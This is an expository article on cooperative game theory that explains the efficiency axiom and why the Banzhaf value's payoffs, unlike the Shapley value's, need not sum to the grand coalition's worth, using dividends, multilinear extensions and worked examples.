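# The efficiency axiom for cooperative game values, and why the Banzhaf value fails it

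## What does the efficiency axiom require?

The efficiency axiom requires that the amounts a rule assigns to the players of a game sum to exactly what all the players can achieve together. It belongs to cooperative game theory, which takes as given what each group of players could obtain by working together and asks how much each individual should receive or how much each individual matters. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley made efficiency one of the axioms behind the Shapley value, which he published in 1953. The best-known rule that violates the axiom is the Banzhaf value, which grew out of the lawyer John Banzhaf's work on voting power. Both rules average the amounts a player adds by joining each possible group of the other players, but they weight those amounts differently, and the Banzhaf values do not always sum to what all the players can achieve together.

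### Games and their worths

A cooperative game with transferable utility, or TU game, consists of a finite set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns each subset $S$ of $N$ a number $v(S)$, called its worth. The subsets are called coalitions, and $N$ itself is the grand coalition. The only condition on $v$ is that the empty coalition has worth 0. A game is therefore specified by the worths of its $2^n-1$ non-empty coalitions, which means seven numbers for three players and more than a million for twenty.

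"Transferable utility" means that a coalition can divide its worth among its members in any way. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, imagines money in the background that transfers payoff between players at a one-to-one rate. Wiese (2010), in the textbook *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, calls this a serious assumption and justifies it only where money measures utility and the players are risk-neutral. Efficiency depends heavily on this assumption, because adding the players' amounts is meaningful only if they are all in the same unit.

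The players can be people, parties in a parliament, or towns that share a waterworks. In *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026), they are segments of a highway, and the worth of a coalition is toll revenue.

A value is a rule that assigns one number to each player in every game. Two three-player games will serve as examples. In the unanimity game, the grand coalition of all three players is worth 1 and every smaller coalition is worth 0, as when three partners each hold one key to a safe with three locks. In the majority game, any coalition of two or more players is worth 1 and a single player is worth 0, as in a committee of three that decides by simple majority.

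### Marginal contributions, averaged in two ways

The marginal contribution of a player $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$ is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the change in the coalition's worth when $i$ joins. It varies with the coalition. In the majority game, a player adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to a coalition of one, and 0 to a coalition of two, which already has a majority. To give each player a single number, a value has to average these contributions over coalitions, which requires assigning a probability to each coalition.

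The Shapley value imagines the players entering a room one at a time, with all $n!$ orders equally likely. Each player receives the marginal contribution to the group already inside, averaged over the orders:

$$Sh_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede player $i$, because the members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders and the players after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders.

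The Banzhaf value does away with the queue. Every coalition of the other players is equally likely to be the one that player $i$ joins, and there are $2^{n-1}$ of them:

$$Ba_i(v)=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

Equivalently, the Banzhaf value is a player's expected marginal contribution when each of the other players tosses a fair coin to decide whether to be present. With three players, a given player can meet the empty coalition, either of two single players, or the pair. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so each of these four gets 1/4. The Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally, so the empty coalition and the pair get 1/3 each, and the two single players get 1/6 each.

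Banzhaf proposed his measure in 1965 for voting games only. According to van den Brink's *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes* (2009), Guillermo Owen extended it to all TU games in 1975, as did Pradeep Dubey and Shapley in 1979.

Each player's Shapley value is 1/3 in both small games. In the unanimity game, the last player to arrive adds 1 and the others add nothing. Each player comes last in two of the six orders, which gives 1/3. In the majority game, the second player to arrive completes the majority and adds 1. Each player comes second in two of the six orders, which again gives 1/3.

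The Shapley value gives each player 1/3 in both games, even though every player has a veto in the unanimity game and any two players can do without the third in the majority game. Both games have a total of 1 to distribute and three players in identical positions, so any value that gives identical players equal shares and distributes the whole total must give each player 1/3.

### Harsanyi dividends

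The two values are easier to compare after one has taken a game apart. The Harsanyi dividend of a coalition, which owes its name to the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of the coalition's worth that none of its smaller subcoalitions accounts for. A single player's dividend is just that player's stand-alone worth. For larger coalitions one subtracts the dividends of everything inside:

$$\Delta_v(T)=v(T)-\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq T}\Delta_v(S).$$

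The dividend of a pair is $v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})$, the gain from working together instead of apart. A coalition can have a large worth and a dividend of zero. In an example from *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks*, a group's entire revenue of 90 comes from two pairs within it, whose dividends are 60 and 30, so the group's own dividend is zero.

The two small games have these worths and dividends:

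| Coalition | Unanimity: worth | Unanimity: dividend | Majority: worth | Majority: dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two players | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

In the majority game, the three pairs have dividends of 1 each, for a total of 3. The grand coalition is worth only 1, so its own dividend must be −2.

Dividends let us write any game as a weighted sum of simple games, called unanimity games. For a fixed coalition $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ gives a coalition the worth 1 if it contains every member of $T$, and 0 otherwise. (The three-player unanimity game above is $u_N$.) Any game $v$ is the sum of $\Delta_v(T)\,u_T$ over all non-empty $T$, and *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) restates the result that this is the only way to write $v$ as a weighted sum of unanimity games. For example, the majority game is $u_{\{1,2\}}+u_{\{1,3\}}+u_{\{2,3\}}-2u_{\{1,2,3\}}$.

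Both value formulas are weighted sums of worths. If a game is a sum of other games, its values are therefore the sums of theirs, and it is enough to find out what each formula does with $u_T$. A player outside $T$ never changes the worth of any coalition in $u_T$ and receives 0. A member of $T$ adds 1 when all the other $|T|-1$ members are already there, and adds 0 in every other case. Everything turns on how probable that is:

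- If the players arrive in random order, it happens when the player is the last of $T$'s members to come in. Each member is equally likely to be last, so the probability is $1/|T|$.
- If each of the other players is present on the toss of a coin, it happens when $|T|-1$ independent tosses all come out the right way. The probability is $1/2^{|T|-1}$.

Multiplying by the dividends and adding up gives the two formulas that van den Brink sets side by side:

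$$Sh_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\Delta_v(T)}{|T|},\qquad Ba_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\Delta_v(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}.$$

Both values give each member the same share of a dividend for coalitions of one or two members. At three members, the Shapley share is 1/3 and the Banzhaf share is 1/4, and the Banzhaf share becomes a smaller fraction of the Shapley share as the coalition grows. As a check on the Shapley formula, a player in the majority game belongs to two pairs and the grand coalition, and so receives $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac23=\tfrac13$, as before.

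### Neither more nor less than v(N)

A value $\varphi$ is efficient if, in every game $v$,

$$\sum_{i\in N}\varphi_i(v)=v(N).$$

The words "in every game" matter, since a value that hits the total in some games and misses it in others is not efficient.

The equation combines two demands, which Wiese writes as separate inequalities. Feasibility requires the players' amounts to sum to no more than $v(N)$, because the players cannot share out more than they produce. The second demand, no waste, requires the amounts to sum to no less than $v(N)$. If they sum to less, the grand coalition can do better by dividing the remainder equally among the players. Suppose three players with a joint worth of 1 receive 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Dividing the remaining 0.3 equally raises these amounts to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so no player has a reason to object.

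Breaking these demands has different consequences. A value that assigns the players more than $v(N)$ in total can't be carried out unless an outsider makes up the difference, whereas one that assigns less can be carried out but leaves part of $v(N)$ undistributed. An argument for feasibility is therefore not enough to justify efficiency, though writers who defend efficiency as a single condition rarely say which demand they mean.

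The efficiency axiom constrains only the total payoff, so any fairness a value has must come from other axioms. Giving all of $v(N)$ to player 1 is efficient, and so is splitting it equally regardless of contribution, but a rule that pays every player 100 is not. Wiese illustrates this with a market in which a left glove and a right glove together are worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. Efficiency alone allows any price for a left glove, including a negative one.

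The Shapley value is efficient. In any order of arrival, the first player receives $v$ of the first player alone, the second receives $v$ of the first two minus that amount, and so on. When these contributions are added, every intermediate worth appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is $v(N)$. The Shapley value averages each player's contributions over all orders, so the players' averages also sum to $v(N)$.

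### The other axioms and Shapley's theorem

Four further axioms come up constantly in the literature on values:

- Symmetry: if two players $i$ and $j$ make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, then $\varphi_i(v)=\varphi_j(v)$.
- Additivity: if one adds two games $v$ and $w$ coalition by coalition, each player's number in the combined game is $\varphi_i(v)+\varphi_i(w)$.
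- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- Dummy player: a player who adds exactly the stand-alone worth $v(\{i\})$ to every coalition receives $v(\{i\})$.

A null player is a dummy player whose stand-alone worth is 0, so the dummy player axiom implies the null player axiom. Serrano, however, uses "dummy player" for an axiom about players who contribute nothing, and Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, warn that other texts also confuse the two terms. Symmetry also has a second version, which says that renaming the players only renames the payoffs. Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2025), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, call the two versions "equal treatment" and "anonymity".

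Shapley's theorem of 1953 states that the Shapley value is the only value that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2025) shows what each axiom contributes. In the unanimity game $u_T$, the null player axiom gives 0 to everyone outside $T$. Symmetry gives all members of $T$ the same amount, and efficiency fixes that amount at $1/|T|$. Additivity then extends the result to every other game. The Banzhaf value satisfies the other three axioms, so by the theorem it must fail efficiency.

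Of the four axioms, Serrano considers additivity the least compelling as a principle of fairness and describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple to compute. He reports that Peyton Young characterized the Shapley value without additivity in 1985, proving that it is the only value that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality. Marginality means that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games receives the same amount in both. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) instead dropped efficiency in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, which led them to a family of values called semivalues. They still thought efficiency was a natural requirement for a value that describes a fair division, but they were interested in values that describe the prospect of playing a given role in a game.

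### Shapley's carrier axiom

The list of four axioms came later. Shapley used three, and included efficiency in an axiom about carriers. A coalition $T$ is a carrier of a game if $v(S) = v(S \cap T)$ for every coalition $S$, so players outside $T$ add nothing to any coalition. The carrier axiom requires that the members of any carrier $T$ together receive exactly $v(T)$.

The carrier axiom is equivalent to efficiency and the null player axiom taken together. The grand coalition is always a carrier, so the axiom implies that the players' amounts sum to $v(N)$. If player $i$ is a null player, the remaining players also form a carrier, and their worth is also $v(N)$ because $i$ adds nothing. They therefore receive all of $v(N)$, which leaves 0 for $i$.

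The converse also holds. Everyone outside a carrier $T$ is a null player and receives 0. By efficiency, the members of $T$ together receive $v(N)$, which equals $v(T)$ because $T$ is a carrier.

This matters when reading older statements of the theorem. Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses the label "efficiency" for the carrier axiom, which requires the equation above and also that null players get 0. The Banzhaf value does give null players 0, and it violates the axiom only because its payoffs need not add up to the worth of the grand coalition.

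### One property, several names

Many authors call the efficiency axiom Pareto optimality or Pareto efficiency. Dubey and colleagues use the terms interchangeably, and Wiese offers "the Pareto axiom" as an alternative name. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other feasible outcome makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. In a TU game, this is equivalent to requiring that the players' payoffs sum to $v(N)$. If feasible payoffs sum to less than $v(N)$, the players can divide the remainder so that everyone gains. If they sum to $v(N)$, one player can gain only if another loses. This equivalence depends on the worth being freely divisible. If players cannot transfer payoff to one another at a fixed rate, Pareto optimality is still defined but no longer reduces to a condition on the sum of payoffs.

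Older texts on cooperative games call the efficiency equation "group rationality". They pair it with individual rationality, the condition that each player $i$ receives at least $v(\{i\})$, and call a payoff vector that meets both conditions an imputation. The word "rationality" suggests a reason for the efficiency condition, that a sensible group would not settle for less than it can get.

When players share a cost, efficiency is usually called budget balance. In an example from Wiese, two towns could build separate water systems for 11 and 7 million euros, or a shared one for 15 million. Budget balance requires the towns' bills to sum to 15 million. The example can also be treated as a game about savings, in which the two towns together are worth $11+7-15=3$ million and efficiency requires their shares of the savings to sum to that amount. The two requirements are equivalent because each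 town's bill is its stand-alone cost minus its share of the savings.

Economists also use "efficient" in another sense. In mechanism design, the study of rules such as auctions that steer people with private information towards a collective choice, an efficient rule picks the outcome with the greatest total benefit to the participants. A sealed-bid auction that gives a painting to the bidder who values it most is efficient in this sense, whatever the winner pays and whoever receives the money. Mechanism designers treat budget balance, which concerns those payments, as a separate property that often conflicts with efficiency. The efficiency axiom for values is closer to budget balance, because it takes $v(N)$ as given and requires only that the amounts assigned to the players add up to it. Funaki and colleagues mention related notions of efficiency in exchange economies and in school choice,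 where efficiency can conflict with the absence of envy and with stability.

Serrano even says that the axiom should have a different name, since an "efficient" value can divide the proceeds of a wasteful arrangement. Suppose three shops earn 1 each on their own but only 2 in total after a merger. An efficient value divides the 2 among the owners, although they would have earned 3 in total by staying separate. This cannot happen in a superadditive game, where two coalitions with no common members are always worth at least as much together as separately. The unanimity game and the majority game are both superadditive, so in each game no division of the players into separate groups yields more than the 1 that the grand coalition is worth.

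## Why do Banzhaf values not add up to the worth of the grand coalition?

The Banzhaf values of a game need not sum to $v(N)$ because, when all coalitions have equal weight, the worths of the smaller coalitions do not cancel in the sum. Two three-player games with $v(N) = 1$ show this. In the unanimity game, a player adds 1 only when both of the others are already present, which is one of the four coalitions the player can join, so each Banzhaf value is 1/4 and the total is 3/4. In the majority game, a player adds 1 when joining exactly one other player, which is two of the four coalitions, so each Banzhaf value is 1/2 and the total is 3/2.

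A count of pivotal players makes these totals less mysterious. Toss a fair coin for each of the three players to decide who is present, and call a player pivotal if the coalition's worth would change were that player to switch between present and absent. In both games a player's Banzhaf value is the probability of being pivotal, so the Banzhaf total is the expected number of pivotal players. The coins can fall in eight equally likely ways:

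| Players present | Ways this can happen | Pivotal players, unanimity | Pivotal players, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Two | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average over the eight ways | | 6/8 | 12/8 |

That average need not be 1. The Shapley value avoids the problem because it has players join one at a time, and in every order exactly one player's arrival raises the worth from 0 to 1.

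### The total as a sum over coalitions

To get the Banzhaf total of an arbitrary game, count how often each worth enters the sum. The worth $v(S)$ enters the Banzhaf value of each member of $S$ with a plus sign, as the worth after that member has joined. It enters the Banzhaf value of each player outside $S$ with a minus sign, as the worth before that player joins. There are $|S|$ members and $n-|S|$ outsiders, which leaves a net count of $2|S|-n$:

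$$\sum_{i\in N}Ba_i(v)=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(2|S|-n)\,v(S).$$

The sum of the Banzhaf values increases with the worth of each coalition containing more than half of the players and decreases with the worth of each coalition containing fewer than half. For three players, the sum is 3/4 of $v(N)$, plus a quarter of the combined worth of the three pairs, minus a quarter of the combined worth of the three single players. In the majority game, the sum exceeds $v(N)$ because each pair is worth as much as the grand coalition.

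Napel (2017) uses the same count for individual voters in *Voting Power*. A voter has a swing when joining a coalition turns it from losing to winning, and the voter's number of swings equals the number of winning coalitions that include the voter minus the number that do not. One of Napel's examples is a council of five with voting weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, in which a motion needs 51 votes. The winning coalitions are one pair, six triples, all five groups of four, and the full council. The formula gives $[(-1)\cdot1+1\cdot6+3\cdot5+5\cdot1]/16=25/16$. Napel's individual values have the same sum, with 11/16 for the first voter, 5/16 for the second and 3/16 for each of the other three.

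The same calculation shows why the Shapley values add up to $v(N)$. In that sum, $v(S)$ appears with weight $(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!/n!$ for each member of $S$ and is subtracted with weight $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$ for each outsider. Multiplying these weights by the number of members and the number of outsiders gives $|S|!\,(n-|S|)!/n!$ in both cases, so the terms cancel. Only $v(N)$ remains, with a total weight of 1, because the grand coalition has no outsiders. Robert Weber's general conditions for an efficient value require this balance at every nonempty coalition except $N$. The Banzhaf weights meet it only for coalitions that contain exactly half of the players.

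### The total as a sum over dividends

Harsanyi dividends show which games go wrong. In the unanimity game $u_T$, each of the $|T|$ members receives $1/2^{|T|-1}$, so the Banzhaf total is $|T|/2^{|T|-1}$. Multiplying by the dividends and adding up gives

$$\sum_{i\in N}Ba_i(v)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq N}\frac{|T|}{2^{|T|-1}}\,\Delta_v(T).$$

The worth $v(N)$ is the plain sum of all the dividends, so the factor in front of each dividend is the fraction of it that the Banzhaf value hands out:

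| Members of $T$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's share | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/512 |
| Fraction handed out | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 5/256 |

Each additional member of $T$ adds one share but halves the size of every share. From the third member on, each addition therefore reduces the total, which approaches zero as $T$ grows. The halving also means that if two members of $T$ merge into one player, that player receives the sum of their two shares.

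Since no factor exceeds 1, the Banzhaf total cannot exceed $v(N)$ when all dividends are positive or zero. An overshoot requires a negative dividend in some coalition of three or more players, as in the majority game. There the pairs' dividends sum to 3 and the grand coalition's dividend is −2, so $v(N)=1$. The Banzhaf value counts only three quarters of the −2, which makes the total $3-\tfrac32=\tfrac32$. A shortfall therefore comes from joint gains that the value only partly distributes, and an overshoot from overlaps between smaller coalitions that it only partly subtracts.

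Casajus, Kohl and Näther (2013), in lecture slides from the University of Leipzig, define an axiom called "Banzhaf efficiency", which requires the players' amounts to sum to the expression above. The Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies this axiom together with additivity, symmetry and the null player axiom. The proof follows Shapley's, except that the members of $T$ share $|T|/2^{|T|-1}$ in the game $u_T$ instead of 1. The idea goes back to Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, whose version for voting games fixes the total at the number of all players' swings divided by $2^{n-1}$. These theorems show that the axioms for the Shapley and Banzhaf values need to differ only in the total, but they do not justify the Banzhaf total, because nobody would propose such an axiom without having the Banzhaf value in mind. Napel concedes that the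 scaling condition is artificial.

### Games in which the total is right

The factors for one and two members are both 1. A game with one or two players has no larger coalitions, so its Banzhaf value is efficient and equals the Shapley value. The same holds for larger games whose dividends all come from single players and pairs. For example, suppose a coalition's worth is the number of friendships among its members. Each friendship is a dividend of 1 for one pair, and both values give each friend half of it, so the values add up to the worth of the grand coalition however many people take part.

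With three players there are no other cases. The gap between $v(N)$ and the Banzhaf total is a quarter of the grand coalition's dividend, so the total is right only if that dividend is zero. With four or more players, gaps can cancel. Take a committee in which players 1 and 2 both hold a veto and need the support of at least one of players 3 and 4. This game equals $u_{\{1,2,3\}}+u_{\{1,2,4\}}-u_N$. The Banzhaf value loses a quarter of each triple's dividend, a half in all, and it also drops half of the −1 that belongs to the grand coalition. The two errors offset each other:

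| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |

The totals agree here, but the individual numbers do not. A correct sum in a particular game is therefore no evidence that the Banzhaf value divides the worth as the Shapley value would. Contributions can also cancel within each player's average. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) contains a three-player game in which every player makes one positive contribution and an offsetting negative one, so all three Banzhaf values are 0.

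### The slope of a curve at one half

The factors $|T|/2^{|T|-1}$ have a geometric meaning, which comes from a construction by the game theorist Guillermo Owen. A game fixes the worth of a coalition only when each player is either in or out. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, filled in the cases between. Let each player $j$ be present with probability $x_j$, independently of the others. The multilinear extension of $v$ is the expected worth of the coalition that results:

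$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Bigl(\prod_{j\in S}x_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-x_j)\Bigr)v(S).$$

If every $x_j$ is 0 or 1, this is the worth of the coalition of players with $x_j=1$. "Multilinear" means that $f$ is linear in each probability separately, so raising $x_i$ from 0 to 1 moves $f$ at a constant rate from the expected worth without player $i$ to the expected worth with player $i$. The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is therefore player $i$'s expected marginal contribution, given the other players' probabilities. When those probabilities are all 1/2, every coalition of the other players is equally likely, so the derivative at the midpoint of the cube is player $i$'s Banzhaf value, as Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value*.

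Now give all players the same probability $t$ and write $g(t)=f(t,\dots,t)$ for the expected worth. The function $g$ starts at $g(0)=0$, when nobody comes, and ends at $g(1)=v(N)$, when everybody does. A small increase in $t$ raises all $n$ probabilities at once, so the slope of $g$ is the sum of the $n$ partial derivatives. This gives

$$\sum_{i\in N}Ba_i(v)=g'(\tfrac12),\qquad v(N)=g(1)-g(0)=\int_0^1 g'(t)\,dt.$$

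The Banzhaf total is the slope of the curve at its midpoint, whereas $v(N)$ is the average slope over the whole way from 0 to 1. A curve can be steeper or flatter in the middle than it is on average, and for this reason the total can miss $v(N)$ in either direction. The two small games show both cases:

| Game | $g(t)$ | Slope $g'(t)$ | Slope at 1/2 | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | $t^3$ | $3t^2$ | 3/4 | 1 |
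| Majority | $3t^2-2t^3$ | $6t-6t^2$ | 3/2 | 1 |

Under unanimity, the chance that all three players are present is only 1/8 at $t=1/2$, so most of the increase comes after that. Under majority rule, the curve is S-shaped and steepest at $t=1/2$.

The Shapley value averages where the Banzhaf value takes a single reading. Owen's theorem, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates for use in machine learning, says that player $i$'s Shapley value is the integral of $\partial f/\partial x_i$ along the diagonal of the cube:

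$$Sh_i(v)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

Let the players arrive at independent, uniformly random times between 0 and 1, which puts them in a random order. A player who arrives at time $t$ finds each of the others already there with probability $t$. Averaging the player's expected marginal contribution over the arrival time gives the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value. Let $g(t)$ be the expected worth of the coalition present at time $t$. Its slope $g'(t)$ is the sum of the players' expected marginal contributions at time $t$, so the Shapley values add up to the integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1, which is $v(N)$. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) gives this argument for voting rules, using the slope formula known in probability theory as Russo's lemma.

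A unanimity game $u_T$ has the curve $t^{|T|}$, since all $|T|$ members must be present, so for any game, $g(t)$ is the sum of the terms $\Delta_v(T)\,t^{|T|}$. The slope of $t^a$ is $a\,t^{a-1}$, which at $t=1/2$ equals $a/2^{a-1}$, the factor from the dividend formula. The slope is constant for a single player and $2t$ for a pair, so in both cases its value at $t=1/2$ equals its average between $t=0$ and $t=1$. For three or more members, the slope curves upwards, and its value at $t=1/2$ is below its average.

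Replacing the probability $1/2$ with another fixed probability $t$ that each player is present does not make the value efficient. The players' expected contributions then sum to $g'(t)$, where $g(t)$ is the expected worth of the random coalition. In the unanimity game on a pair, efficiency requires $2t=1$, so $t=1/2$. In the unanimity game on a triple, it requires $3t^2=1$, so $t\approx0.577$. No fixed $t$ satisfies both equations, so no value of this kind is efficient for all games with three or more players.

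The Shapley value can also be described by coin flips if all the players' coins share the same random bias. Napel, who credits Philip Straffin with the comparison, supposes that each voter supports a proposal with some probability. If one probability, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, applies to all voters, a voter's chance of being pivotal is the Shapley value. If each voter's probability is drawn independently, that chance is the Banzhaf value. In both models, each voter supports half of all proposals on average. The models differ only in whether voters tend to vote together, and this difference determines whether the values always add up to the worth of the grand coalition.

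### How large the error becomes

With three players, the total differs from $v(N)$ by a quarter or a half. With many players, it can be close to zero or a large multiple of $v(N)$. Under unanimity, the Banzhaf total is $n/2^{n-1}$, which falls to about 0.02 for ten players. Under simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, a voter is pivotal when the other $n-1$ split evenly. O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives this probability as about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ for large $n$. Multiplying by $n$ gives a total of about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, which grows without limit.

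| Players | Banzhaf total, unanimity | Banzhaf total, simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| 11 | 0.011 | 2.71 |
| 101 | $8\times10^{-29}$ | 8.04 |

In an assembly of 101, each member has a Banzhaf value of about 0.08 and a Shapley value of 1/101, or just under 0.01. The Banzhaf values therefore add up to about 8, although the grand coalition is worth only 1.

The curves explain the growth. Under unanimity, $g(t)=t^n$ stays close to 0 until $t$ is near 1, so it is almost flat at $t=1/2$. Under majority rule, the result is nearly certain once $t$ differs noticeably from 1/2, by the law of large numbers. Kalai and Lifshitz note that the outcome remains in doubt only over an interval of width proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The curve climbs from near 0 to near 1 over that interval, so its slope there must be of order $\sqrt n$.

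These two rules have the extreme totals among voting rules in which a coalition is worth 0 or 1, extra support never turns a win into a loss, and the grand coalition wins. The coalition formula shows that the total is largest when every coalition with a positive weight $2|S|-n$ is worth 1 and every coalition with a negative weight is worth 0, which is simple majority rule. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) includes the same fact as an exercise.

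To find the smallest possible total, we can seat the $n$ players in a circle and build a coalition by starting with any one of them and adding the others clockwise. The coalition goes from losing to winning at some point, so each of the $n$ starting points yields at least one swing. These swings are all different, because the sequences have no coalitions in common except the empty one and the full one. Every rule therefore has at least $n$ swings and a Banzhaf total of at least $n/2^{n-1}$, which is the total under unanimity.

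In large games too, the Banzhaf values can add up to nearly 1, yet still differ widely from the Shapley values. Kalai and Lifshitz describe an election between two candidates that the majority decides unless the margin is below $n^{2/3}$ votes, in which case one particular voter, the judge, decides alone. With a million voters, the threshold is 10,000 votes. If every voter tosses a fair coin, the margin is typically around 1,000, so the judge nearly always decides and has a Banzhaf value close to 1. The other voters' values are so small that the total is also close to 1. The judge's Shapley value is only about 0.01, because the margin stays below 10,000 only when the common probability $t$ is within half a percentage point of 1/2.

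### The error by coalition size

In *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, Frank Feys splits the difference between the Banzhaf and Shapley values by coalition size. Feys represents a value by the payoffs it gives in all the unanimity games and measures the squared distance between two values by adding up the squared differences of those payoffs. For each coalition size $a$ below $n$, the difference from the Shapley value then has two perpendicular components. One shifts payoff between the members of $T$ and the other players without changing the total. The other changes every player's payoff by the same amount, which Feys calls the efficiency defect. For the Banzhaf value it is

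$$\delta_a=-\frac1n\Bigl(1-\frac{a}{2^{a-1}}\Bigr).$$

This is the shortfall in $u_T$ spread evenly over all $n$ players. It is 0 when $T$ has one or two players, $-1/(4n)$ when $T$ has three, and $-1/(2n)$ when $T$ has four, and it approaches $-1/n$ as $T$ grows.

For four players, the squared distance between the Banzhaf and Shapley values is 7/48. The triples contribute 4/48 and the grand coalition 3/48, while single players and pairs contribute nothing. Feys's formulas also split this distance into 6/48 from the wrong total and 1/48 from the shift between members and non-members. In small games, then, the two values differ mostly in the total they assign to players.

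Feys also compares the Banzhaf value with mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division, which gives every player $v(N)/n$. With four players, moving from the Shapley value to the best such mixture accounts for about 1% of the squared distance to the Banzhaf value. This share approaches one half as the number of players grows, and Feys takes this as a sign of a lasting structural difference between the Banzhaf value and all such mixtures.

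The limit of one half has a simpler explanation. In a large game, most coalitions contain about $n/2$ players. In the unanimity game of such a coalition, the Shapley value gives each member about $2/n$, while the Banzhaf value gives each member almost nothing. The difference between the two payoff vectors has a squared length of about $2/n$. Half of that comes from the missing total and half from the lost distinction between members and non-members. A rule that gave every player 0 in every game would have the same limit. The limit is one half because the Banzhaf value distributes almost none of the dividends of large coalitions and because Feys counts every coalition equally.

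## What does efficiency do in other solution concepts, and what remains without it?

The definitions of imputations, the core and the nucleolus all include efficiency, which acts as a budget constraint. Without it, one could satisfy every coalition by paying its members more. Values can be defined without efficiency, and dropping the axiom leaves a family that contains both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value. Several theorems characterize the Shapley value using conditions that look weaker than efficiency, but most of these conditions reintroduce the worth of the grand coalition in another form.

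### The budget behind the core

Let $x(S)$ be the sum of the payoffs to the members of a coalition $S$. Imputations, which are efficient by definition, guarantee every player the stand-alone worth. The core extends this guarantee from single players to coalitions. It consists of all payoff vectors with

$$x(N)=v(N)\quad\text{and}\quad x(S)\ge v(S)\ \text{ for every coalition } S.$$

A coalition that receives less than its worth could do better on its own, so its members have grounds to object. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, counts efficiency among the basic properties of a solution because it ensures that the allocation is feasible and wastes nothing.

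In the core, the no-waste half of efficiency is just the inequality $x(S)\ge v(S)$ for $S=N$, so the grand coalition objects to waste for the same reason that a pair objects to receiving less than it is worth. The feasibility half, $x(N)\le v(N)$, is the only condition that limits payments from above. Without it, large enough payments to every player would satisfy all coalitions in any game.

In a glove market, player 1 owns a left glove, players 2 and 3 each own a right glove, and a matching pair is worth 1. Players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, so in the core they receive at least 1, which leaves nothing for player 3. By the same argument for players 1 and 3, player 2 also receives nothing.

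| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total | Players 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1 |

The Banzhaf payoffs give every coalition at least its worth, but they add up to 5/4, and the market produces only 1. The Shapley payoffs add up to 1, but they give players 1 and 2 a combined 5/6, although these two could earn 1 by themselves.

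The core of the three-player majority game is empty. Each pair must receive at least 1, and adding these three requirements counts every player twice, so the payoffs must total at least 3/2, but only 1 is available. The Banzhaf value gives each player 1/2, which meets all three requirements but exceeds the available total. A theorem by Olga Bondareva and Shapley generalises the calculation. Weights on the coalitions are balanced if they are non-negative and, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if, for all balanced weights, the weighted sum of the coalitions' worths is at most $v(N)$. In the majority game, a weight of 1/2 on each pair gives a sum of 3/2, which exceeds $v(N) = 1$.

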